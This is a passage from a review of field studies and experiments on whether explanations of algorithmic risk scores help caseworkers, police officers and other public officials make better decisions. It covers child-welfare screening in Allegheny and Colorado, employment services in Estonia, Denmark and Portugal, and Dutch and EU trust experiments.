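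A feature attribution would have corrected some of these beliefs. For instance, it would have shown whether the number of children raised or lowered the score, and that the model did not use welfare records. It would also have made manipulation easier, as the county reasonably feared. But secrecy did not remove that risk. One worker, who correctly believed that the type of allegation affected the score, was reluctant to enter too many allegations if they would raise it unfairly.

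### Facts outside the records

Workers who disagreed with a score usually did so because of something they had learned on the phone. In one case, they overrode a high score that was based mainly on the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they screened in a case with a low score because the caller described worrying details about a visiting relative. Screeners also learned to recognise "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other and drive up the score with each call. The model received the allegation only as a category, such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict". Kawakami and colleagues think this extra knowledge explains an earlier finding, from the county's records, that staff were able to override mistaken scores.

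A list of inputs would have helped with the father, whose records would have been on it, but not with the visiting relative, who was not in the data.

The workers also wanted to know whether the child was safe now, but the model predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. The designers had chosen this horizon to make staff consider longer-term risk as well. Some workers liked the idea, but they were unsure how to combine a two-year forecast with an allegation made that morning. A supervisor gave the example of teenagers reported for truancy, who could get high scores because of their families' histories even though missing school did not put them in danger. One screener thought the prediction target was circular, because only the agency can remove a child and its own involvement therefore makes removal more likely.

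A county official had earlier described the workers' focus on the immediate allegation as a problem of trust. That seems at best half right, since several workers objected to what the model was built to predict, and would have done so however accurate it was. The disagreement also makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake. Suppose a supervisor screens out a call about a truant boy with a score of 19, and the county removes him from home eighteen months later. This is underreliance if the decision is judged against the model's target, but the supervisor may have been right that the boy was safe on the day of the call.

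### Agreeing for other reasons

Some workers followed the score because they thought management expected it. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Nobody had told the workers what rate was acceptable, but they felt they had exceeded it in some months, and some said they occasionally agreed with the score against their own judgment. When they wrote down why they disagreed, they often heard nothing or received a reply explaining why the score had been correct, and several had given up writing down their reasons.

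One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. During the observation, the same screener switched from screening a case out to screening it in after seeing a score that was high but below the mandatory level, and said, "I have to recommend it". With only an interview, the researchers would have recorded the opposite of what happened. A better explanation of the score also seems unlikely to help a worker who goes along with it to avoid trouble.

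The staff wanted explanations. One screener suggested showing the top three influences on each score. Others wanted to know which family members had contributed and by how much, and one wondered whether dead relatives counted. They had the most trouble with scores between about 10 and 14, which they generally disregarded because a middling number was no use to them without context. Several also wanted help justifying decisions to others. The caseworkers who investigated the families could not see the score, and they sometimes complained to a supervisor about having to investigate families who seemed low-risk.

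Saxena and Guha spent two years studying the use of algorithms at a child welfare agency. Caseworkers had to collect information about families, enter it into the algorithms, and then do extra work to fix the processes the algorithms had disrupted, which the researchers call repair work. One simple tool did lead to better outcomes for families. It was built around how the caseworkers themselves made decisions, and the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

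### Five displays in Colorado

For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked for about a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar score. The model, a linear regression with 461 inputs, also predicted removal from home within two years. In Colorado, a team usually decides each case in five to ten minutes and spends much of that time weighing what its members call risk factors and protective factors.

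The researchers first gave three teams real past cases with only the score. When the score disagreed with their intuition, the teams tended to ignore it or invent a reason for it. One team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. The researchers then designed five displays and, after interviews, tested four with 13 screeners. For each case, the screeners could mark more than one display as helpful.

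| Display | What it showed | Case analyses in which screeners called it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific details | Each input's SHAP share, as a red or blue bar | 91.8% |
| Factor distributions | The percentage of children with a given score whom the county had removed from home, and the range of their inputs | 20.5% |
| Sandbox | The new score after changing up to four inputs | 16.4% |
| Factor importance | The inputs that mattered most across all cases | 0% |
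| Similar cases | Timelines of past cases with similar inputs | Not tested, because of the screeners' objections |

This is the strongest evidence so far that front-line officials like feature attribution, and it deserves some weight. The percentages refer to 73 case analyses, although Zewe (2021), in the MIT News article *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, reports the first figure as more than 90% of the screeners. The details page was the default, which gave it a considerable advantage over pages that the screeners had to open, since the task normally takes a few minutes.

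The result is some evidence against the view, based on the previous section's analysis, that officials need past outcomes more than a list of inputs. The factor distributions page came closest to giving an error rate, and it did poorly. But it combined one useful percentage with charts of many inputs, and the screeners had already warned that it held too much to read during a decision. Nobody tested a single line giving only the percentage.

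Their objection to similar cases is also stronger in child welfare than it would be elsewhere. The outcome on those timelines was removal, which the agency partly decides, so a screener who copied past decisions could make the pattern self-fulfilling. An employment counsellor who looks at how long earlier claimants took to find work sees an outcome that employers largely decided. The software also used a crude measure of similarity to choose the Colorado cases, giving every input equal weight.

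The screeners' answers about trust are more worrying. The researchers asked what had made them trust the model more or less in each case. The most common reason for trusting it, given in ten answers, was that the score agreed with their intuition. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the senior researcher, told Zewe that screeners wanted information that would help them reconcile disagreements with the model or would confirm their intuition. Only information that helps with disagreements is likely to improve a decision. If a screener and the model are both wrong about a family, a list of plausible reasons will make the screener more confident in the mistake.

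### Changing the words on the bars

The screeners liked the bars, but many of the labels confused them because the model's inputs had names that suited the people who built it. One line stated that the child had siblings and then gave the value "False". The researchers rewrote such lines as plain statements, in this case that the child does not have siblings. Pyreal, a later software framework, makes such rewording a standard step in producing an explanation, as *Pyreal* (2023) describes for the same kind of screening.

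Age caused a different problem because the model had one input for the child's age and several more for age bands. A band could have a long bar while age itself had almost none. In the sandbox, one participant could not tell whether changing one input would change the others. The researchers merged these inputs into a single line and added up their shares. For a linear model like Colorado's, this sum can recover exactly what age contributed, but it is less reliable when a model's inputs interact, as in the earlier example with a duplicated age.

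They also cut the default list from more than 400 inputs to the ten with the largest contributions. They relabeled "positive" and "negative" contributions as "risk factors" and "protective factors", because a screener would be unlikely to call a higher risk positive. The screeners already used the new terms in their discussions.

Some factors made little sense to participants even when they were clearly worded. One participant saw that having two parents with no date of birth on file counted strongly towards a lower score, and could not imagine why that would be protective. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) adds that screeners were puzzled by inputs about whether the family received food aid, which seemed to have nothing to do with the prediction. In Zewe's example, three earlier referrals may lower a child's score because the average child in the database has had more. A screener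 who sees this may decide that a working model is broken. A line giving the average would prevent that misunderstanding.

The missing birth dates are harder to deal with. The agency may never have recorded them because it had few dealings with those parents, but the gaps did not protect anyone. It would be true to say that they lowered the model's score, but calling them a "protective factor" makes a false claim about the family. The researchers borrowed the screeners' vocabulary to make the display easier to read, but this also made it easier to mistake for evidence about the child. Zytek and colleagues observe that the screeners mostly wanted explanations that were accurate about the case and had almost no interest in the model itself, which is all that SHAP describes.

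The screeners saw a similar danger in the finished sandbox, which they worried people would take as advice. In early interviews, they had asked for what-if explanations that would show how to reduce a child's risk, but the model could not provide these because it had not been trained on causal relationships. They suggested keeping the sandbox for supervisors reviewing past decisions.

### Consultants who already had a list

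Since 2020, staff at Estonia's unemployment insurance fund have had a tool called OTT, which estimates the chance that a client will find work within 180 days and lists the factors that influenced the estimate. This is roughly what the Allegheny screeners were asking for. *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-day workshop in Tartu, led from the University of Augsburg, in which five employment consultants and case managers designed a better version.

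The consultants wanted to know why a client had received a low or high estimate, why a given factor affects finding a job at all, and what a client could do to improve the prediction. One said she would not use OTT's predictions in a meeting, because it would make a poor impression if she could not explain the reasons to her client. The consultants designed a pop-up window with short texts, since they already saw plenty of graphics and could paste text into a client's action plan. Each factor would come with a suggestion for the client. They also wanted to be able to correct the tool when they knew something it had left out.

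Their sample texts include two explanations for a client who lives in the countryside without a driving licence. One is that, statistically, people in rural areas without a licence are less likely to find a job. The other is that the client will find it harder because fewer workplaces are within reach. A client would probably prefer the second, and it may well be true, but OTT's model only learned which characteristics were associated with finding work. Someone would have to establish the reason separately, and also whether learning to drive would help. The consultants were asking for advice about the labour market, and the estimate was mainly a way to start that conversation.

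All five came from one department, and they generally trusted the tool, partly because it usually agreed with them. They also found it hard to say what they wanted from an explanation, so the researchers supplied terms from the academic literature, such as "explainability", "fairness" and "control". This helped start the discussion but must have influenced what they said.

### Advice as backing

Danish caseworkers saw another use for AI advice. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, held a workshop with about 35 of them, nine or ten of whom had worked in job centres. The participants discussed an invented 40-year-old jobseeker with arthritis and early signs of depression. They voted on whether an algorithm should make, advise on or have no role in each of four decisions.

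Nine voted to let the algorithm decide whether to request medical records, 14 wanted its advice, and nobody wanted it excluded. Nearly everyone wanted its advice on whether to begin with a gentle internship (20 of 21) and on whether the internship was going well (19 of 21). Opinion was more divided on whether to move the jobseeker to a less demanding internship after a health evaluation, with 7 of 21 wanting no algorithm involved.

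Some of this enthusiasm was about justifying decisions to other people and had little to do with making better ones. A manager has to approve the cost of medical records, so a caseworker could use the algorithm's advice to support the request. One participant imagined telling the jobseeker that most people in the same situation would benefit from the plan. That claim would be honest only if the office had evidence that the internship helped such people.

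The researchers then interviewed job-centre caseworkers and sat in on their meetings, and found that the decision was less simple than it had seemed. Caseworkers said that a jobseeker may take a request for medical records as a sign of distrust, which could damage the relationship they relied on. Someone about to leave a psychiatric hospital may not have a diagnosis yet, and the records are irrelevant if someone lost their job through downsizing. Flügge and colleagues conclude that caseworkers, too, can oversimplify a decision when they think about it in the abstract.

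One workshop participant wanted software to warn him if a jobseeker had failed to complete any of nine internships, but he did not want the warning archived, because the judgment was his to make. His objection is understandable, but a supervisor who later reviewed his decision would need to know what he had seen.

### The questions, and what would answer them

Studies like these are good at finding needs that designers had not thought of. They also reveal workarounds, such as running a score twice with different relatives, and misunderstandings, such as a missing birth date that looks like a protective factor. They don't show whether decisions improve when an agency gives its staff what they ask for, since none of them compared the accuracy of decisions made with and without an explanation. Zytek and colleagues could not have made that comparison, because their test cases used artificial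 inputs and had no real outcomes to check against. An Allegheny screener who could see the top three influences might notice that the father in jail was one of them, or might see two plausible influences and stop looking.

With that caution, the table lists caseworkers' requests alongside the information that would meet them. The questions are condensed, and the answers in the last two columns draw on the previous section's analysis of feature attribution.

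| What caseworkers ask | Where it came up | What would answer it | Does a feature attribution supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is this score so high or so low? | Allegheny, Colorado, Estonia | The most influential inputs, in plain words, with the comparison group | Yes, as an account of the model |
| Whose records raised it? | Allegheny | Influence grouped by family member | Yes, if the software adds up the shares for each person |
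| Does it take account of what I have just learned? | Allegheny, Estonia | The data sources, how recent they are, and what they leave out | In part. It can expose a wrong or irrelevant record, but a fact outside the data does not appear |
| What would the score be without this record? | Allegheny | A second run without it | No. The change in the score can differ from the record's share |
| What does the score predict, and how much should it count today? | Allegheny, Colorado | A definition of the outcome and time span, and a guideline on combining it with other evidence | No |
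| What should I make of a middling score? | Allegheny | What happened in earlier cases with that score | No |
| Why does this factor matter for finding a job? | Estonia | Research on causes in the labour market | No |
| What could the client do about it? | Estonia | Evidence on which measures help similar people | No |
| How do I justify this to a manager, a colleague or the client? | Allegheny, Denmark, Estonia | The facts and the rule behind the decision, in text that the caseworker can reuse | In part. It gives reasons for the score, which may not be reasons for the decision |
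| What happens when I report a mistake? | Allegheny, Estonia | A reply, and a record of any correction | No |

The display that Colorado's screeners found most helpful fully answers only the first two of these ten questions. The groups started with different information, which helps explain the difference. People who have only a number naturally begin by asking where it came from, as the workers in Allegheny and Colorado did. The Estonian consultants already had a list of factors, and they still asked what the factors meant and what to do about them. Five people in one office are too few to show that this is the usual order, but an agency that adds a list of inputs should expect further questions.

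Agencies can answer several of these questions without a new method of explanation. Allegheny could have told its screeners on a single page what the score predicted, which databases it drew on and which it had stopped using. The Estonian consultants asked for courses on how OTT works, and Weitz and colleagues recommend covering this general material in training and keeping explanations of individual predictions for meetings with clients. Questions about causes and remedies are harder to answer, because an employment service would have to find out which of its measures work, and for whom.

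## Experiments in which officials judged simulated cases

To learn whether an explanation changes decisions, researchers usually give officials invented cases and show only some of the officials the explanation. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen ran such an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers in May 2021 (*‘Just like I thought’*).

### Where to wait for the robbers

Each officer read up to three short scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) in which the suspects had just fled and the dispatcher wanted help closing off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended one of two locations. The officer then chose a location.

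The researchers varied two things at random. The recommended location either matched what an officer would expect or went against it, which they had worked out beforehand by interviewing officers. The recommendation also came either alone or with a one-sentence reason. Crossing the two gives four versions of each scenario, known as a 2 × 2 design. The reasons, slightly condensed, were these:

| Scenario | Reason for the location officers expected | Reason for the other location |
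|---|---|---|
| Burglary near the border; two suspects on a scooter with a German plate | It is on the quickest route to Germany | Burglars often flee along quiet roads |
| Cash-machine robbery; two suspects in a fast car | Robbers often flee by the highway | The suspects cannot then escape into the next town |
| Stabbing; suspect driving east | It is a central point on a major road heading east | Many possible escape routes meet there |

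These are short reasons in everyday words about the world, not feature attributions, which describe the model. They are closer to what the Estonian consultants wanted. But the researchers had prepared a plausible reason for either location, so an officer could learn nothing from the fact that the system gave one.

After each scenario, the officers rated how far they trusted the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

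| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice went against the officer's intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matched the officer's intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice about 0.38 points more when it matched their intuition (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Adding an explanation raised trust by about 0.13 points (interval −0.13 to 0.40), so its effect could easily have been zero. The officers had noticed the explanations, since they rated the explained advice as more detailed.

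### What 124 officers could have shown

The officers made 294 judgments in total. The width of that last interval implies that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.38 points, or a third of a standard deviation, but would have missed an effect half as large about seven times in ten. It is therefore decent evidence that these one-sentence reasons have no large effect on trust, but only weak evidence against a small effect. Selten and colleagues accept that a larger sample might find a small effect, but doubt that it would matter in practice.

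An explanation is most useful to officials when the advice contradicts what they think. In those scenarios, average trust was 0.25 points higher with an explanation, while for matching advice it was 0.01 points lower. The difference between these two effects may be due to chance. The study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 points or more, which is more than twice the effect of intuition itself.

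The researchers conclude that officers trust and follow advice that confirms their judgment. They tested whether officers follow such advice only indirectly, by relating each officer's trust to whether the officer chose the recommended location. Officers who trusted the advice more followed it slightly more often. In the simpler of the researchers' two models, an officer who rated the advice 4 followed it about 52% of the time, and one who rated it 6 about 63%, where choosing at random would give 50%. If an explanation raised trust by 0.40 points, the top of the interval, and trust caused following, officers would change their choice in about 2% of cases.

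Also, some officers counted as "following" the system may have agreed with it by coincidence. An officer who would have gone to the highway anyway counts as following a recommendation to go there, even if she never read it. A fifth group of officers chose locations without a recommendation, and their choices would have shown how much of the agreement was coincidence. The researchers left this group out because it could not test the hypotheses they had registered in advance.

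They interpret the extra trust in matching advice as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. It could also be good reasoning. Suppose an officer and the system each pick the better of two locations 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, their shared choice is right 84% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The officer would therefore be right to trust the system more when it agrees with her, unless both had learned the same mistaken pattern, for example from years of patrols in the same few streets.

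### Why trust is a poor outcome

Neither location in this experiment was right or wrong, so nobody could judge whether an officer had decided well. The researchers had only a measure of what officers would expect. Overreliance and underreliance are undefined in such a design, so researchers have to use trust as a proxy.

Trust ratings are a poor way to judge an explanation. One question on the scale asked officers whether they trusted that the system had used all relevant information. If the system had missed a closed road, an officer who answered 7 would be mistaken, but the answer would still count in the explanation's favour. As the earlier arithmetic showed, trust can also rise without any gain in accuracy. People can also follow a recommendation without trusting it, as some Allegheny workers did when they went along with scores they disagreed with.

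Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, measured both trust and decisions. Their participants were 12 retired Dutch police officers and, in a second study, 180 members of the public with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read invented diary notes and police intelligence, chose a place to send a patrol, saw an AI assistant's choice, and made a final decision. One group saw no explanation of the AI's choice, while the others saw one in text, pictures, or both.

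The text included a confidence percentage, an explanation of what the remaining percentage might reflect, weights for the main factors, and a mention of a similar case from police records.

Among the retired officers, those who saw text and pictures together reported the most trust, an average of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others. But there were only 12 officers across four groups, and the researchers report no statistical test of the difference. The larger study found no detectable effect on trust. No type of explanation in either study improved the measures of *appropriate* trust, such as following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Members of the public did rate the pictures, with or without text, as more useful than no explanation, and people who found an explanation useful also tended to trust the assistant more. An agency that asked its staff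 about these displays would probably have received favorable feedback, even though the displays did not improve appropriate trust.

The decisions were poor. The officers chose the right location in about four of the eight rounds, and the public in about three. The researchers had designed the rounds so that the notes indicated the right location in five and the assistant recommended it in four, so anyone who followed only the notes would have done better than the average in either group.

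The way the researchers assigned right and wrong answers may explain part of this. The assistant had plenty of data about the area in four rounds and little in the other four, and it was right in half of each. A participant who sensibly relied on it more when it had more data therefore gained nothing. Explanations can help people tell good advice from bad only if they contain something that differs between the two, and here the amount of data, one of the most natural clues, was no different for right and wrong answers.

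Twelve members of the public said they accepted the assistant's answer when an explanation was hard to follow, because checking it was too much work. Half of the retired officers said they reasoned for themselves first and then looked at the recommendation. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend judging public-sector systems by the quality of decisions rather than by trust.

### Permits, rules and a known right answer

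Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, asked participants to grant or refuse applications for asylum or residence in the Netherlands. The researchers built the cases from the immigration service's published rules and used only cases in which the correct decision was not in dispute. Participants received the relevant legislation and then judged 30 cases in one of three ways: with no algorithm, with a suggestion from a set of written rules that they could inspect, or with a suggestion from a machine-learning model, accompanied only by the model's certainty as a percentage. Half of all the suggestions were wrong.

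| Correct decisions out of 30 | No algorithm | Machine learning | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced participants | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Experienced participants | 25.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| All | 23.2 | 24.7 | 25.8 |

Participants did best with the written rules, whose reasoning they could trace. They also caught most of the mistakes. To reach 25.8 correct decisions when only 15 suggestions are right, they must have rejected at least 72% of the wrong ones on average. With machine learning, the minimum is 64%. (The published F statistics are too high, apparently because of an error in the calculation, but recalculating them from the same table still leaves clear differences.)

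This is the most encouraging result for explanations in this group of experiments, but the improvement is somewhat strange. People did better with the suggestions than without them, even though suggestions that are wrong half the time are no more accurate than a coin toss when there are only two possible answers. They cannot have gained by trusting the suggestions. Perhaps the suggestions made them look at each case again, or the obvious mistakes were easy to discard, which would have made the remaining suggestions more reliable. Participants in the rules group could also read how the rules applied to each case, and may have learned the law that way.

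The effect of the explanation remains unclear because the two kinds of advice differed in their mistakes as well as in whether people could see the reasoning. The rules did not cover some exceptions and ambiguous wording. The model failed because of errors in its training data and because it missed subtle differences between cases. One kind of mistake may be easier to spot. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have had to show some participants the rules' suggestions without the rules.

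Most participants were students on master's programmes that prepare people for government work. The researchers had trouble recruiting officials and tested only a few. "Experienced" meant mainly that someone had applied for a Dutch visa or permit, as international students had. Participants with that experience made 3.3 more correct decisions, a larger difference than either algorithm made. This suggests that knowing the procedure helps people notice when advice about it is wrong, but it is not evidence about veteran caseworkers.

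### A score against a colleague's judgment

Officials may override unexplained advice if other evidence contradicts it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested this in three experiments in which participants played members of a Dutch school board choosing which of three teachers on trial contracts to let go. For each teacher, they saw a score predicting future performance and a short written evaluation by a personnel officer. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

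Half of them read that an algorithm had produced the score, and half that human consultants had. This comparison matters because following a number is not in itself automation bias. People might defer just as much to a number from a consultant. The table gives the share who let go the teacher with the lowest score:

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
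| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens are reasonable participants here because volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. In every group, a large majority let go the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The two differences among citizens were small enough to be due to chance, but the civil servants clearly followed the algorithm less than they followed the consultants. These results do not fit the worry that people defer to advice because it comes from a machine.

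It is unclear whether the participants decided well. All of them read that the score was 95% accurate at predicting performance, which gave anyone who believed it a strong reason to follow the score, but roughly nine in ten did not. If the figure was true, this was probably underreliance on a large scale. Participants may have been right, though, if they doubted the figure or thought a board should care about more than predicted performance. Because everyone saw the figure, the experiment does not show how it affected decisions, but a bare claim of accuracy evidently did not outweigh a few sentences from someone who knew the teachers.

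### Following advice selectively

People may also follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call *selective adherence*. To test for it, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a common Moroccan-Dutch one, El Amrani.

In the second experiment, 12.3% of citizens of Dutch descent let the teacher go when she was called El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch name. The evidence for a real difference is borderline, because it passes the usual threshold only with a one-sided test (p = 0.042, against 0.083 for a two-sided test), which the researchers justify by having predicted the direction. Most of the gap came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Among them, the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% among people who thought an algorithm had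 produced it. The difference between these two gaps may be due to chance, but it does not support the researchers' prediction that algorithms make selective adherence worse.

Civil servants showed the opposite pattern, letting El Amrani go in 5.0% of cases and the teacher with a Dutch name in 8.3%. Their survey took place in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and had used an algorithm that took nationality into account. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made them alert to discrimination. That seems likely, and those who had not heard of public bodies using algorithms followed the algorithm's score about as often as the consultants'. But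 there is no survey of the same officials from before the scandal, and officials may differ from citizens in other ways.

The police experiment concerned advice that agreed with experience, such as an officer's expectation that robbers will take the highway, rather than with prejudice, such as a board member's lower expectations of a teacher called El Amrani. An official may find it hard to tell whether an expectation comes from experience or prejudice, and advice that matches either can feel equally convincing.

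### Overseeing a system that discriminates

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked whether people would correct a discriminatory system if its preferences were clearly visible. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were used to making the kind of decisions studied, though not as public servants.

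The applicants were real. Beforehand, 528 people had done sums against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if a chosen applicant had done more sums or repaid more. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- 460 decided without AI.
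- 474 had advice from a "fair" system, which did not use gender or nationality.
- 477 had advice from a "generic" system, which used both, and which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans.

The screen showed how each characteristic counted for or against each person. When the generic system compared a man and a woman, the line for gender could show two pluses for him and two minuses for her. The pluses and minuses came from LIME, a feature-attribution method. The researchers also told the participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

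The professionals followed the generic system as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discriminatory outcomes from the generic system. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before seeing the pairs, German participants tended to state a preference for Germans, and Italian participants for Italians. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team that ran the project, had earlier reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", so the equal rates may mean that neither system had much influence.

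Everyone who received advice also received the explanation, so the experiment did not test advice without one. It shows that a clear display of a system's discriminatory preferences, along with a warning, can fail to protect the people affected. The participants may well have understood the display. But they were earning money from their choices, and in the researchers' checks the generic hiring model predicted better than the fair one (91.3% accuracy against 84.5%). An overseer who noticed the minuses beside "Female" therefore had a financial reason not to act on them. In the follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) responds to that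 request by suggesting that decision-makers receive data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Older results and a wider comparison

Much of the earlier evidence on selective use of advice concerns American pretrial decisions, in which a judge considers how likely a defendant is to offend again. In experiments that Green and Chen published in 2019, members of the public predicted this risk from descriptions of real arrests, with or without an algorithm's assessment. As Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount, participants followed the algorithm more closely when it rated a black defendant high risk or a white defendant low risk. Another team found in the same year that participants did not significantly change their predictions in response to an algorithm, even when they learned that it was accurate or were paid for correct predictions.

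In the later Dutch results, civil servants showed the reverse of selective adherence after a scandal, so it is not a fixed trait. Participants in the Commission's experiment were free to reject biased advice but rejected it no more often than fair advice. This complicates the hopeful reading of the police study, that officials who do not trust AI blindly can correct its mistakes.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, provides the broadest evidence on human-AI combinations in general. It found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to fall short of that standard in decision tasks and to exceed it when the people were better than the AI. Janssen and colleagues' result fits this pattern, because their participants were right 77% of the time on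 their own, while the suggestions were right only 50% of the time. This is a reason not to expect the same benefit from a tool that is usually better than the staff.

### Why the results differ

These experiments seem to disagree about whether explanations work, but they set people different problems.

| Experiment | Who decided | Was there a right answer? | What could they check the advice against? | Did some people get advice without an explanation? |
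|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues | 124 police officers | No | Their own experience | Yes |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 12 retired officers; 180 members of the public | Yes, assigned by the researchers | Invented notes | Yes |
| Janssen and colleagues | Mostly students | Yes, set by law | The legislation and the facts of the case | Yes, but from a different kind of algorithm |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | 1,509 citizens; 1,345 civil servants | No | A colleague's written evaluation | Nobody got an explanation |
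| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 private-sector professionals | Yes, the applicants' actual results | The applicants' characteristics | No |

People who saw the AI's reasoning made better decisions only in the permit experiment, where they could check it against the law. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify a recommendation. A police officer who reads that burglars prefer quiet roads can agree or disagree, but cannot check the claim before deciding.

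Expertise matters for a related reason, since experts already know some of the evidence. The retired officers mostly weighed the advice against their own reasoning, while many members of the public followed it. A result from an online panel may therefore exaggerate how much an explanation would influence officials, whether that influence is helpful or harmful. But students who have just read the legislation and have no other work to do might check more carefully than a caseworker who stopped reading it years ago.

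None of the five experiments gave serving officials cases with known right answers and varied only the explanation. An agency would most want that test before paying for explanations, but it would need many participants. If officials follow advice a little over half the time, as the police officers did, 294 judgments can reliably detect only a change of about 16 percentage points or more. An agency that wanted to measure only how officials respond to wrong advice would have fewer relevant judgments, unless it made the system wrong far more often than any real one.

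### What simulated cases leave out

A bad choice in a survey harms nobody, and the participant doesn't have to answer for it. Fear of blame could make a real official follow the advice more, or look harder for its mistakes. Survey participants also know how they ought to appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that experiments of this kind often fail to reveal discrimination for that reason, and their civil servants took part when the subject was being widely covered in the newspapers.

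Workload also differs between the experiments and real casework. Participants in the permit experiment took between 20 and 75 minutes to judge 30 cases, and several quit because it took too long, so those who remained were presumably more patient. Caseworkers with a full waiting room have to keep working through their cases, but they can stop reading the explanations to save time.

Every participant also decided alone, unlike the child welfare screeners in Allegheny and Colorado. Colleagues may catch a mistake that one person would miss, or persuade someone who doubts the score to follow it. Selten and colleagues note that police officers, too, often work in small teams and under pressure to decide quickly.

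Repeated use may matter most. Participants judged between one and 30 cases, usually without learning whether they had been right. Selten and colleagues observe that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of very reliable systems, such as aviation. Someone who meets a wrong suggestion in every second case, as in the permit experiment, soon learns to check, but an official whose tool has been right for the last forty claimants may not look at the explanation for the next one.

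## A field experiment with employment counsellors

Most participants in those experiments judged fictional people. From October 2019 to June 2020, Wan and colleagues ran an experiment in which they gave a list of SHAP factors to employment counsellors who were registering real claimants. They later checked which claimants had stayed out of work.

The researchers' papers identify the agency only as a public employment service in the European Union, but it was almost certainly Portugal's Instituto do Emprego e Formação Profissional (IEFP). *Projects*, a web page of Nova SBE, the business school where three of the four researchers worked, describes a model of long-term unemployment built with IEFP and a "field intervention" to compare screens for the model. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) adds that IEFP's counsellors use risk ratings when they assign people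 to retraining, job-search training or other help.

### The screen and the choice

Counsellors at this service must assess every new claimant's risk of long-term unemployment. During the experiment, they ran the new model and saw its rating of low, medium or high, along with the probability it was based on. Internal rules also required them to look at the rating from the service's older model. They then kept the new model's rating or replaced it with their own, and rated their confidence in the final choice from 1 to 5.

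The 79 counsellors at three job centres saw an extra panel on their screens showing the main factors behind each rating. The panel listed the six inputs that had most raised the risk for a high rating, the six that had most lowered it for a low rating, and three of each for a medium rating. The control group, 77 counsellors at three other centres, saw no factors. The researchers assigned whole centres at random because technical limitations prevented them from assigning individual counsellors.

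The researchers collected the outcomes in December 2021, eighteen months after the last registrations. They treated a high rating as a prediction of long-term unemployment and a medium or low rating as a prediction that the claimant would avoid it. A counsellor who changed a rating from high to medium was therefore right only if the claimant avoided long-term unemployment.

### Inferring what counsellors believed

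Wan and colleagues expected a list of factors to do harm when it contradicted something the counsellor already believed. They inferred these beliefs from the control group's overrides instead of asking the counsellors. To do this, they used LASSO, a form of regression that keeps a few strong predictors and discards the rest.

The researchers used a LASSO regression to find the claimant characteristics that best predicted a high rating from the model. These included being over 56, receiving a social integration subsidy (a form of income support) and, more weakly, having a college education. The researchers used another LASSO regression to find the characteristics that best predicted whether a counsellor would lower, keep or raise the model's rating. College education was the strongest predictor. Counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings and seldom raised them. The researchers concluded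 that the model linked a degree to higher risk, while the counsellors linked it to lower risk. They found no other conflict of this kind.

The inference about the counsellors is weaker than the one about the model. Someone who lowers a graduate's rating may agree that graduates are at higher risk but think the model exaggerates it. In the companion paper that Wan and colleagues published in 2022, for example, claimants with the social integration subsidy were more likely to end up with a high final rating, yet counsellors also tended to lower the model's rating for them.

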